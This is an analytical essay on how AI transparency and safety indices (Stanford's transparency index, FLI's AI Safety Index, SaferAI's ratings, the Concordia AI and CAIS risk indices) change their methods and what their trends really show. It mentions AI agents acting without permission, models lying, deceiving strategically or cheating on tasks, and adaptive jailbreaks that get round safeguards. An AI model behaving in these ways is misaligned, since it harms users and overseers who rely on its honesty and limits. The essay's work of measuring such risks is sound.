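| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |

Wan and colleagues write in summary that earlier progress "has deteriorated". They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they list differences in indicators, companies, reporting methods and disclosures as possible causes of the fall. Stanford HAI's announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), reports the drop in the average "with this change in criteria in mind", but its headline presents the decline as a fact.

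The following year, the list of main findings in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, no longer included the caveat. Under a heading stating that AI companies "grew less transparent this year", it gives the averages of 37, 58 and 40 without mentioning that the indicators had changed, so a reader would take them for measurements on one scale.

### How much of the 2025 fall came from the companies' conduct

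The average fell by 17.2 points, from 57.9 to 40.7, partly because the two averages cover different companies. The published scores are enough to calculate how much each change to the list of companies changed the average.

| Companies included | Scores used | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 from the 2024 edition | 2024 | 57.9 | |
| The nine that are in both editions | 2024 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
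| The same nine | 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 from the 2025 edition | 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

The companies that left had scored above average, and the four newcomers averaged only 21.5. Together these changes account for 11.1 points, or about two thirds of the fall. This part of the fall came from rating a less open group of companies in 2025 and isn't evidence that any company became less open. The estimate is imprecise because the newcomers have no scores on the old indicators and none of them submitted a report. They might have scored higher under the 2024 method.

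The nine companies in both editions had a smaller average decline of 6.1 points, but their results varied widely. Seven lost an average of 14.6 points, while IBM and Writer gained an average of 23.5.

How the team collected information also seems to matter. The average score of the seven companies that submitted their own reports in both years fell by only 1.9 points, from 56.0 to 54.1. Anthropic and Mistral, for which the team prepared the 2025 reports, lost an average of 21 points. Across the 2025 edition, companies that submitted their own reports averaged 54 and the rest averaged 25.

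The method explains only part of that gap. Wan and colleagues compared companies that wrote their own reports with those that did not, using six indicators that depend on publicly visible information, such as a list of changes to the model. The companies that wrote reports scored 4.6 out of 6 and the others scored 3.5, so companies that don't report also tend to be less open in general. Declining to report is itself a form of company behavior. According to Stanford CRFM, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. The new scoring criteria did not cause this drop, although the team also contacted a different set of companies and asked them different questions. Anthropic did not prepare a report, but it still discussed its results with the team at length.

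The remaining question is how the nine companies would have scored in 2025 if the team had used the 2024 indicators and procedure. Call that unknown average x. The change in their scores then consists of two parts:

−6.1 = (x − 55.3) + (49.2 − x)

The first bracket is the change in conduct, and the second is the effect of the new method. If x were 50, the companies would have become 5.3 points less open, and the new method would have lowered the score by another 0.8. If x were 60, they would have become 4.7 points more open, but the new method would have more than offset that gain by lowering the score 10.8 points. Both values of x fit the totals equally well, so the totals alone cannot show whether the companies became more or less open.

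Nobody has published x, and it can't be fully recovered now. To measure it, the team would have had to score the companies on both sets of indicators at the time (overlap scoring). Going back to the 2025 reports would not be enough, because companies wrote them in answer to the new questions. A company that left out something only the old checklist covered might have disclosed it if asked.

The nine unchanged indicators offer a partial check. Wan and colleagues use them to give examples of how individual disclosures changed, but don't report an overall score. Stanford CRFM has published the 2024 scores on every indicator and a scored report for each company in 2025, so a researcher could count the points gained and lost. Nine companies and nine indicators give 81 pairs to compare, so a net loss of five points would equal about 6 points on the 100-point scale, and a few borderline decisions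 could change the result. The nine indicators are also not a random sample, since the team kept the ones it saw no need to rewrite.

Scoring can become stricter even when an indicator's definition stays the same. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they might round half-points down in a future edition. If they did so in 2025, the nine old indicators also became harder to satisfy. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed in 89% of cases, up from 85% the year before, but they could agree this often even if both had become stricter.

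Scores for particular topics suggest where the new method mattered most. Companies' share of the available points for disclosing what their models can do fell from 89% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, although 12 of the 13 companies still published evaluations of their models' capabilities. The 2025 average is low mainly because only two companies released what outsiders would need to repeat those evaluations, and none met a new requirement to report how far the test questions overlap with the training data. Seven companies earned the remaining point, for listing the capabilities they had deliberately trained for.

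The decline in scores for computing power is more likely to be real, because Wan and colleagues describe their questions on it as largely unchanged. Companies earned 51% of these points in 2024 and 26% in 2025. The low 2025 figure isn't explained by the addition of new companies, since the nine returning companies averaged only 30%. The loss of companies that dropped out could explain part of the fall. One of them, a joint project by Hugging Face, ServiceNow and the research group BigCode, had earned every available point in 2024 for the resources that went into its model.

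### What companies no longer disclosed

The most direct evidence of deterioration is that some companies gave less informative answers to the same questions. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs reported training its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, the small units of text that models process, but gave no figure for its next model. It also stopped reporting training compute, energy use and carbon emissions, all of which it had disclosed the year before.

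Meta described the kinds of harmful content it wanted Llama 2 to avoid, but published neither a similar description nor a technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI explained in some detail how reviewers and automated systems enforced its rules for using GPT-4, but the equivalent document for o3 contains much less on the subject.

"Withdrawn" here means that the companies stopped supplying the information for their newest models, not that they erased the old information. Anyone who wants to know about the newest models is worse off, so this is a real deterioration in what the index is supposed to measure, regardless of how the team rewrote the checklist.

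Mistral's 37-point drop is harder to interpret. In 2024, the company submitted a report on Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone can download. In 2025 it submitted none, and the team scored Mistral Medium 3, whose weights are not public. Mistral lost the point for open weights and all its points for the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power. If Mistral's most important model is now closed, the lower score is deserved. But the company may have lost some of the points because it did not choose the model or make its own case.

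The index also missed some deteriorations. AI21 Labs reported one year that it used 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. The next year it reported about 1,500 chips, split roughly 60 to 40 between the two makers. The second answer is vaguer, but Wan and colleagues note that such changes did not affect the score.

Some companies have become more explicit about their refusals, which the index doesn't reward. Anthropic describes the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google acknowledges that it doesn't disclose the information for 30, and sometimes gives a specific reason, such as the risk of attackers tampering with its training data. In earlier editions, companies often wrote nothing in such cases. Readers learn more from an explained refusal than from silence, though less than from the information itself.

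The six companies in all three editions averaged about 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, so they kept about two fifths of their 2024 gain even though many indicators had become stricter. Wan and colleagues write that scores returned to their 2023 levels, which is roughly true of the averages for all companies but not of these six.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
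| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −23 |

Among the six companies, AI21 Labs rose from fifth place to first, and Meta fell from first to last. The new checklist alone is unlikely to explain shifts this large, because all six companies faced the same questions in 2025, though it could still suit some companies better than others. Five of the six also had the benefit of writing their own reports in 2024 and 2025, which no company could do in 2023.

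### Why the makers changed the checklist

The team could have avoided most of this uncertainty by keeping the old indicators, but it had good reasons to change them. Some points had become too easy to earn. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing several capabilities in very general terms, and Wan and colleagues see no use in learning that a language model can do "text generation". Under the new indicator, the company must say which capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

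The list the team wrote in 2023 was also outdated by 2025. It did not cover training data generated by other AI models or the technical standards that let AI agents work with other software, both of which had become important. A company could have earned every point on the old list while withholding much about how it now builds and sells its models.

Keeping the checklist unchanged would also have made improvement harder to register. In 2024, companies already earned around 90% of the points in several areas, so they had little left to gain there. Bommasani and colleagues gave this as a reason to raise the thresholds or add new indicators. On the new list, the average company has almost 60 points left to gain, so later editions have more room to show progress.

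Not every change made the index stricter. The team now asks for a company's five largest sources of a given type of data instead of all of them. A company that lacks information because a supplier holds it can earn the point by explaining this and naming the supplier. The team also gave companies an example of a good answer for each indicator, and IBM followed the format of these examples almost everywhere. IBM's record score shows that a company can rise a long way on the new list, though some of the rise may reflect a better understanding of what the team wanted.

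Bommasani and colleagues note that the Human Development Index changed several times in the 1990s and 2000s, mostly in response to academic criticism, and is still among the most trusted indices of its kind. Revising an index therefore need not ruin it. But it is easier to keep scores comparable across editions when the makers can recalculate earlier years, as the World Bank did with its governance indicators. The Stanford team can't do that for most of its new questions because it didn't ask companies those questions in 2023 or 2024.

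The greater danger is that the makers of an index only ever make its standards stricter. Suppose that companies become more open by 8 points between editions, and that each time the makers tighten the indicators enough to remove 8 points. The average would stay at 40, and readers would conclude that nothing had changed. Fariss believes that something similar happened to human rights scores over several decades. The makers of an AI index could do the same in a few years, even with a sound reason for each revision. The Future of Life Institute made a much smaller change when it added two indicators to its AI Safety Index in 2026, but the scores before and after it are also not strictly comparable.

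The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models, and the penalties for failing to comply took effect in August 2026. Training data has been among the least transparent topics in every edition. The team matched its 2025 questions on data to the official template for these summaries, and expects scores to rise as a result. If it leaves those questions unchanged in the next edition, readers will see whether companies have become more open.

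## Expert grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute changes its indicators far less than the Stanford team does, but its scores depend more on reviewers' judgement, which can shift even when the indicators stay the same. The institute claims that stable indicators make both progress and gaps visible, and four editions of its AI Safety Index are now available to test that claim.

### From evidence sheets to a grade

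For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute chose nine companies, mainly because their models ranked highly on a public leaderboard and they were still investing in new ones. It sent them a 35-question survey and collected company documents, news reports and test results until 3 June. Its staff then sorted the evidence into six grading sheets, one for each domain. Each sheet describes what its indicators cover and lists the findings on each company.

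Seven outside reviewers read the sheets and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well. They graded whole domains instead of single indicators, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The sheets describe absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. It then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score and converts that back to a letter, apparently by rounding down.

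Suppose five reviewers give a company C, C, C+, C+ and B− in one domain. These grades are worth 2.0, 2.0, 2.3, 2.3 and 2.7, so the domain average is 2.26, a C. If one reviewer had given a C+ instead of a C, the domain average would be 2.32, a C+, but the overall score would rise by only 0.01.

Reviewers' freedom to set weights has a larger effect. The risk assessment domain has three indicators on a company's internal testing and three on testing by outsiders. If the internal testing deserves a B and the external testing a D, a reviewer who weights them equally gives the company 2.0, a C. A reviewer who counts external testing twice as heavily gives it 1.67, about a C−. Both weightings are defensible, but if all the reviewers switched from the first to the second between editions, the company would lose about 0.3 points in that domain without having changed anything. Its overall score would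 fall by about 0.05, which is more than OpenAI lost when its grade fell from C+ to C.

The institute acknowledges this tension between experts' discretion and consistency. Discretion lets a reviewer treat a very serious failure as more than one item among nine. However, because the reviewers never graded indicators separately, nobody can recalculate the Summer 2026 scores with the two new indicators left out. The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

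### Scores since 2024

The first edition was the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The table gives every company's grade and score since then.

| | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C, 2.13 | C+, 2.64 | C+, 2.67 | C+, 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+, 1.32 | C, 2.10 | C+, 2.31 | C, 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+, 1.55 | C−, 1.76 | C, 2.08 | C, 2.01 |
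| Meta | F, 0.65 | D, 1.06 | D, 1.10 | D+, 1.32 |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | D, 1.11 | F, 0.62 | D, 1.12 | D−, 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | D−, 0.98 | D−, 0.87 |
| xAI | D−, 0.75 | D, 1.23 | D, 1.17 | F, 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | | F, 0.37 | D, 1.02 | F, 0.47 |
| Mistral | | | | F, 0.33 |
| Average of the six companies in every edition | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Indicators | Earlier list | 33, revised | 35 (four new, two dropped) | 37 (two new) |
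| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 (two new) | 7 (one new, two left) |

Scores have risen more often than they have fallen. They rose for five of six companies in Summer 2025 and six of seven in Winter 2025, then fell for seven of eight in Summer 2026. The six companies graded in every edition still average 0.38 points higher than in 2024. The index can therefore register improvement as well as deterioration.

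But some of the rises are as doubtful as the falls. In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute advised DeepSeek to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability", which meant users could easily get its model to ignore safeguards. For the next edition, the institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, including the one on automated jailbreaks. DeepSeek's grade then rose by 0.65, the largest gain of that edition.

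The reviewers may also have changed how much credit they give Chinese companies for obeying Chinese law. In Winter 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, they commended several practices that domestic regulation requires. In Summer 2026, the institute said the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflected the regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". DeepSeek lost 0.55 points in that edition, but the institute's summary doesn't name any safety practice that the company had dropped. DeepSeek's score may therefore have risen and fallen more because of the method and the reviewers than because of anything the company did.

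The institute has presented rises and falls in grades differently. Its Summer 2026 scorecard has a row of arrows for changes in grade, four pointing down and one up. The Winter 2025 scorecard had no such row, although four grades had risen and none had fallen. That edition's opening summary repeated the previous edition's verdict that the industry was "struggling to keep pace with its own rapid capability advances". Further down, the institute credited all eight companies with some progress. The institute may have added the arrows because of its new emphasis on tracking companies over time, but they first appeared when most scores were falling.

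### What the letters hide

OpenAI's downward arrow represents a fall of only 0.03 points. Even if all seven reviewers had graded OpenAI in all six domains, lowering four of the 42 grades by one step would have been enough to cause this fall. OpenAI's grade was so close to the boundary between C and C+ that the Summer 2026 report lists it as C in the scorecard and C+ in the text. Alibaba Cloud lost 0.11 points, more than three times as much as OpenAI, but received no arrow.

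Without the individual grades, readers can only roughly estimate the margin of error. Suppose that reviewers' grades for the same domain have a standard deviation of 0.7, about two grade steps, and that five reviewers grade each domain. If their errors are independent, the standard error is 0.13 for an overall score and 0.18 for the difference between two editions. The falls at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud are smaller than 0.18, and Meta's rise of 0.22 and Z.ai's fall of 0.24 are only slightly larger. Only the changes at xAI, which lost 0.52, and DeepSeek are clearly larger. The real margin may be smaller, because most reviewers graded both editions and a reviewer who is equally strict in both doesn't affect the difference.

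An F covers every score below 0.7. xAI scored 0.65, almost twice Mistral's 0.33, and needs only 0.05 more points for a D−. Mistral could double its score and still get an F. Mistral also got an F in five domains, but its scores there must average about 0.2, because its overall score is 0.33 and its D− for information sharing is worth less than 1 point. Some reviewers must therefore have given it passing grades even in those five domains.

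Most companies' scores could rise much further than they could fall. Z.ai, in the middle of the table, could gain 3.42 points but lose only 0.88. A floor normally makes low scores more likely to rise, yet xAI and DeepSeek lost about half of their points.

It is hard to tell from the domain grades how much companies could realistically improve. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains and has the same letter grade as OpenAI in the sixth. A company that matched the best score in every domain would therefore get less than 2.73, hardly more than Anthropic's 2.66.

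### Where the scores fell in 2026

Eight companies appear in both of the latest two editions, which gives 48 domain grades to compare. Of these, 14 rose, 21 fell and 13 stayed the same, but the falls are concentrated in three domains.

| Domain | Grades that rose | Unchanged | Grades that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Information sharing | 2 | 0 | 6 |
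| Current harms | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Existential safety | 2 | 6 | 0 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated from their pledges to pause development, some of which now depend on what competitors do. This is the clearest deterioration the institute reports, and it discusses the retreat mainly under safety frameworks. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−, and Meta's rose from D+ to C−. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C.

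These grades are consistent with the criticism if the reviewers thought that other improvements in the documents outweighed the lost pledges. They credited Anthropic with detailed thresholds and a commitment to outside audits, and Meta with a better account of how its models could cause harm. Google DeepMind had added manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company to its framework. These changes improve the documents, but they are a poor substitute for a promise to stop. Because the whole domain gets a single grade, readers can't see how the reviewers weighed the improvements against the lost pledges.

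The decline in risk assessment grades is harder to attribute to the companies. The institute writes that the leading companies have "maintained" their documented evaluation processes, but Anthropic and OpenAI fell from B to C+. For this edition, the institute's survey asked for more detail about companies' financial and other ties to the outsiders who test their models. The reviewers then criticised several of these outside tests as not independent enough. They had made a similar complaint in Winter 2025, so the ties probably weren't new, but the reviewers could have given them more weight because they had better information.

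The grades seem to have registered one real decline in testing late, if at all. In Summer 2025, the institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants to measure how much AI could help someone cause biological harm. By Winter 2025, Anthropic's latest assessments included no such trial, which the institute called a deterioration, yet the company's risk assessment grade rose from C+ to B. It returned to C+ in Summer 2026, when no company had run such a trial on the model under review.

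New laws may also have raised the standard. The Summer 2026 sheets list requirements from recent state laws, including California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish a safety framework. The institute told reviewers to treat these laws as context, not as grading thresholds. Still, a reviewer might give less credit for a document that a company now has to publish. That would be a sensible way to judge voluntary effort, but it would make it harder to compare grades between editions.

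### Can the new indicators earn credit?

Both indicators the institute added in Summer 2026 belong to the current harms domain. The first covers serious safety incidents and how companies responded to them. The second covers military use of a company's AI and the policies and safeguards that govern it.

Companies can earn credit on both. Reviewers thought that Alibaba Cloud had "properly addressed" an incident in which AI agents acted without permission, and they praised Anthropic's firm limits on domestic surveillance. But the best possible incident record is an empty one, so a company with no incidents can only maintain its record or worsen it. The published definition gives no date after which an incident stops counting. If incidents count indefinitely, a company can improve its response to them but can't remove them from its record by operating safely. A company could recover if reviewers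 considered only the period since the last edition.

The military indicator can improve as well as worsen, because a company can end a contract or impose new limits. However, the index added this indicator after two years of changes in company policy. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, so a reviewer who marked them down for this in Summer 2026 may have recorded an old change as a new one.

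According to the institute, Anthropic was the only company for which the reviewers explicitly weighed military use. They criticised its "questionable military engagements", although it had refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. xAI has promised to deploy military AI "without ideological constraints", but its grade for current harms was already an F and could not fall further.

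Despite the new indicators, grades for current harms rose at four companies and fell at only two, Meta and DeepSeek. Better test results may have outweighed the new evidence. The institute says documented harms lowered the grades of companies whose models did well in tests, so some grades might otherwise have risen more. Reviewers could have measured the new indicators' effect by grading the domain with and without them.

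### When a company doesn't answer the survey

One of the two ways a company can lose points by not returning the survey is through the information sharing domain, where answering is one of the ten indicators. If all ten had equal weight, going from an A to an F on this one would lower the company's domain score by 0.4 points and its overall score by 0.07.

The company also leaves reviewers with less evidence on other indicators. The survey has 16 questions about whistleblowing, the subject of three of the four governance indicators. If those three fell from D to F because reviewers had nothing to read, the company's governance score would drop by 0.75 points and its overall score by 0.13, again with equal weights. Together, the two effects would lower the overall score by about 0.19 points.

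xAI had answered the survey in Winter 2025 but didn't in Summer 2026. Its governance grade went from D to F and its information sharing grade from C to D. By this rough estimate, its silence could explain a little over a third of its fall of 0.52. Meta did the opposite, answering in Summer 2026 after not doing so in Winter 2025, and its grades rose in both domains. The two companies whose answers had changed thus included the only one to rise and one of the two that fell furthest, so the survey can move scores in either direction.

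It is fair to lower a company's transparency grade for refusing to answer, but the refusal isn't evidence that its whistleblowing policy got worse. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers either. A silent company's score may therefore depend on which reviewers grade it.

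xAI's decline probably wasn't only a matter of silence. Reviewers described "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, which had no data on whether its models could carry out AI research. They also cited reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to create sexual images of minors. That evidence could not lower xAI's letter for current harms, which had been an F before, though it could have lowered the score behind it.

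### The publisher and the panel

The institute also campaigns on AI policy. It organised the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said in the release for the Summer 2026 edition that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios.

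Outside reviewers set the grades, but the Future of Life Institute chooses the reviewers, the companies and the indicators, compiles the evidence and writes the summary. Some reviewers also hold strong public views. One of them, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which advocates AI regulation. On the index's web page, the institute quotes another, the computer scientist David Krueger, who calls companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

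People who study the risks closely may have good reason to hold such views. The views would create a downward trend only if they made reviewers stricter from one edition to the next, and research on democracy scores shows that such a shift is hard to detect. The institute's campaigning doesn't seem to push scores steadily down, since most scores rose in two of the three comparisons between editions.

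The institute could answer part of the question with grades it already holds. Six of the seven reviewers also graded the Winter 2025 edition, so publishing the change in those six reviewers' grades alone would remove the effect of two reviewers leaving and one joining. Publishing each reviewer's grades anonymously would also show whether reviewers who campaign on AI policy had lowered their grades more than the rest.

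To test whether the institute's selection of evidence influences the grades, a team with no stake in AI policy could compile separate evidence sheets on the same companies, and half of the panel could use those sheets for grading instead. If the two halves reported similar changes, the institute's selection would probably not matter much.

### SaferAI's fixed rubric

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, leaves scorers less discretion. For *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises decisions about them. These four parts count equally. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, with quotations and suggestions for improvement.

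Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the four parts, and another did so for the fourth, which covers how companies organise decisions. Two others then checked that the scores were consistent across companies. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

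The researchers calculated the 54% for an imaginary company with every leading practice by combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion. One of their tables lists 51% because, for risk analysis, it uses the highest score of any single company (28%) instead of the total from the best scores on each criterion (39%).

This method shows much more room for improvement than the AI Safety Index does. Anthropic could gain 20 percentage points by adopting what other companies already promise. Companies outside the five leading developers have the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, an Emirati firm whose framework SaferAI helped write, scores 90% for its commitment to yearly external audits. Smaller companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to face situations where they would have to keep them.

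A detailed rubric also lets readers trace a deterioration to particular words. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards. In the final version, from August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. xAI also said in the draft that it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but changed this to "may" in the final version. These changes lowered xAI's scores for outside verification, auditing, escalation and information sharing.

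Google DeepMind's framework also became vaguer between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate, while version 3.0 compares progress with unspecified "historical rates". Version 3.0 also replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. SaferAI's researchers caution that a company may have strengthened its internal practice while simplifying the public document.

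The researchers were looking for commitments that had become weaker, and their tables of changes list only those, so the tables don't show that nothing improved. Version 3.0 also added harmful manipulation to the risks that Google DeepMind tracks. The researchers credit the company for covering that risk when they score its current framework, but the table of changes omits the addition.

Earlier scores support the same conclusion. In July 2025, before version 3.0 appeared, SaferAI rated companies on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Google DeepMind scored 20% both then and in the later paper, even though the listed changes had lowered four of its criteria. If each had dropped by 25 points and carried an average weight, the total would have fallen by about 1.5 points. Smaller drops, lower weights or gains on other criteria could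 explain why it didn't. None of the other four companies gained over the same period: xAI fell from 18% to 16%, Anthropic and Meta each lost one point, and OpenAI stayed at 33%.

SaferAI's first ratings, from 2024, are less useful for comparison. They used a scale from 0 to 5, as *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* explains, and covered all public documents, while the later ratings cover only the frameworks. SaferAI has since promised to keep its method fixed so that readers can follow each company over time.

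The fixed rubric could overstate improvement, because SaferAI scores what a company promises, not whether it keeps the promise. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had committed to share. A company could therefore raise its score by following SaferAI's suggestions on paper, without changing how it develops models.

The researchers mention that Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge and explained the change at length in public. Their scores don't reflect the withdrawal because they graded the May 2025 version of the policy. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. If it used the same 65 criteria, readers could compare the two versions of Anthropic's policy on each one and see how much the company's score fell for dropping the pledge and rose for the new audits.

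## Risk scores that combine model capability with safeguards

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rate companies mainly on their policies and practices. Model risk monitors test the models themselves, and some produce a single score from a model's capability (how much it could help someone cause serious harm) and how well its safeguards prevent this. Developers usually improve both from one model to the next, so total risk can rise even as safeguards improve.

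A simple formula shows how this happens:

risk = capability × share of harmful requests that the model fulfils

The table applies it to three successive models from an imaginary developer.

| | Capability, 0 to 100 | Harmful requests fulfilled | Risk | Highest risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 80 | 30% | 24 | 24 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 20% | 18 | 24 |

Between Model 1 and Model 2, greater capability multiplies the risk score by 1.6 and better safeguards multiply it by 0.75, so the score rises by a fifth. To keep the score at 20, the developer would have had to cut the share of harmful requests the model fulfills to 25%.

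Only a fall in the total should count as an improvement on a risk index, because people are exposed to the total risk. By that standard, Model 2 is a deterioration and Model 3 is an improvement. Model 2's safeguards improved, and a scorecard of developers' safety work should credit that, but a headline saying AI had become safer would be wrong.

At any given capability, the formula treats gains and losses in safeguards alike. If the share of harmful requests that Model 2 fulfilled rose or fell by 10 percentage points, its risk score would rise or fall by 8 points. Scores still tend to rise over time because a new model is seldom less capable than the one before it. This rise reflects a real trend, not an asymmetry in the formula, but anyone who reads the index as a measure of safeguards alone will think safeguards are failing.

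The choice of formula can also determine whether the index shows any improvement. If the index makers averaged capability with the percentage of harmful requests fulfilled, the three models would score 45, 55 and 55, and the index would show no progress from Model 2 to Model 3. Readers can check for this only if the makers publish the capability and safeguard figures separately.

### Concordia AI's Risk Index

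Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform gives models a Capability Score and a Safety Score, and combines them into a Risk Index, where a higher number means greater risk. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of human control over AI.

In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI led with the finding that risks had risen sharply in a year. The cumulative maximum of the Risk Index, which safer models cannot lower, was up 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

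The same report describes several improvements that these percentages leave out. Cyber, biological and chemical risk spiked early in the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax model families, then declined. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models kept low risk scores in all four domains. If those models also became more capable during the year, their safeguards must have improved enough to offset the added capability, but a chart of the Risk Index would show no change. Other families got worse, with sharp rises in loss-of-control risk for Grok and in biological risk for Hunyuan.

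The index could reach record highs without safeguards deteriorating. Concordia AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Most models on its Risk Pareto Frontier were reasoning models. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe, so identifying the frontier requires no formula for combining the two scores.

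Concordia AI also led with good news when it presented its first-quarter report on 29 May 2026. According to the archive of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the report appeared under a headline about diverging trends, in which safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI could announce both findings because it reported safeguards separately from total risk, and misuse separately from loss of control.

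Less than three months later, on 12 August, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. The rise doesn't contradict the earlier headline, since the total can rise while safeguards improve, but it is much faster than in the first report. At the rates Concordia AI gave in 2025, the index would have taken almost three years to triple for loss of control and about seven for chemical risks.

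Models became much more capable in 2026, so a rise of this size could be real. But a new version of a platform can also bring new tests or a new formula, and there were good reasons to want harder tests. The top score on one test of exploiting software flaws had already reached 91.7 in the first report, up from 55.4 a year earlier. A test that close to its ceiling can't register much further growth in capability, so a risk index using it would understate a deterioration.

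Harder tests of safeguards can sharply raise a risk score even when the models haven't changed. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the model's safety performance dropped by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) to its responses. After a drop of that size, a model that scores 90 for safety on ordinary tests, and so fails 10% of the time, would fail 50% to 75% of the time. The simple formula above would then give a risk five to seven and a half times as high.

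That calculation shows why the severalfold figure measures a change in the models only if Concordia AI also ran the older models through version 2.0, so that both sets of scores come from the same tests and formula. It is not evidence that Concordia AI made the change in method it illustrates. Concordia AI should be able to rescore models with published weights, but perhaps not a proprietary model that its developer has withdrawn.

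### A different index with the same name

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also publishes a Risk Index, but it measures capability in separate indices, one for text and one for vision. The Risk Index averages scores from six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The tests cover help with hazardous biology questions, resistance to jailbreaks, lying under pressure, overconfidence on difficult academic questions, strategic deception in text-based scenarios, and harmful actions in text adventure games.

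An index of this kind would show steady progress in the imaginary developer's models, whose failure rate falls from 40 to 30 to 20. An index that multiplied the failure rate by capability would show deterioration and then improvement. Two "risk indices" could therefore both be correct and still move in opposite directions when Model 2 appeared.

Capability and safety rankings also differed in the dashboard's early results, from late 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led both capability rankings but came ninth on the Risk Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind in capability and was the safest model, with a score of 33.6. The biology test may partly measure capability, since it measures how useful a model's answers are. Depending on how CAIS scores wrong answers, a model that knows too little to help could look as safe as one that refuses.

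The CAIS index can show better behaviour as clearly as worse behaviour because it is a simple average of six tests. But it can miss deterioration, because the Risk Index stays the same if a new model fails the tests as often as its predecessor but can do far more damage each time. The index is suited to tracking whether developers are building better-behaved models, while Concordia AI's index comes closer to measuring how much danger those models pose.

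The average also lets unrelated changes cancel out. A 20-point improvement in resisting jailbreaks lowers the index by 3.3 points, and a 20-point increase in overconfidence on exam questions raises it by the same amount. Adding a test would create another problem, because a model's score could change when the model had not. In September 2026, *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the center's newsletter, described a new benchmark that measures how often models cheat on tasks. If CAIS made such a test the seventh in its index, a model that averaged 30 on the first six and scored 50 on the new one would rise to 32.9.

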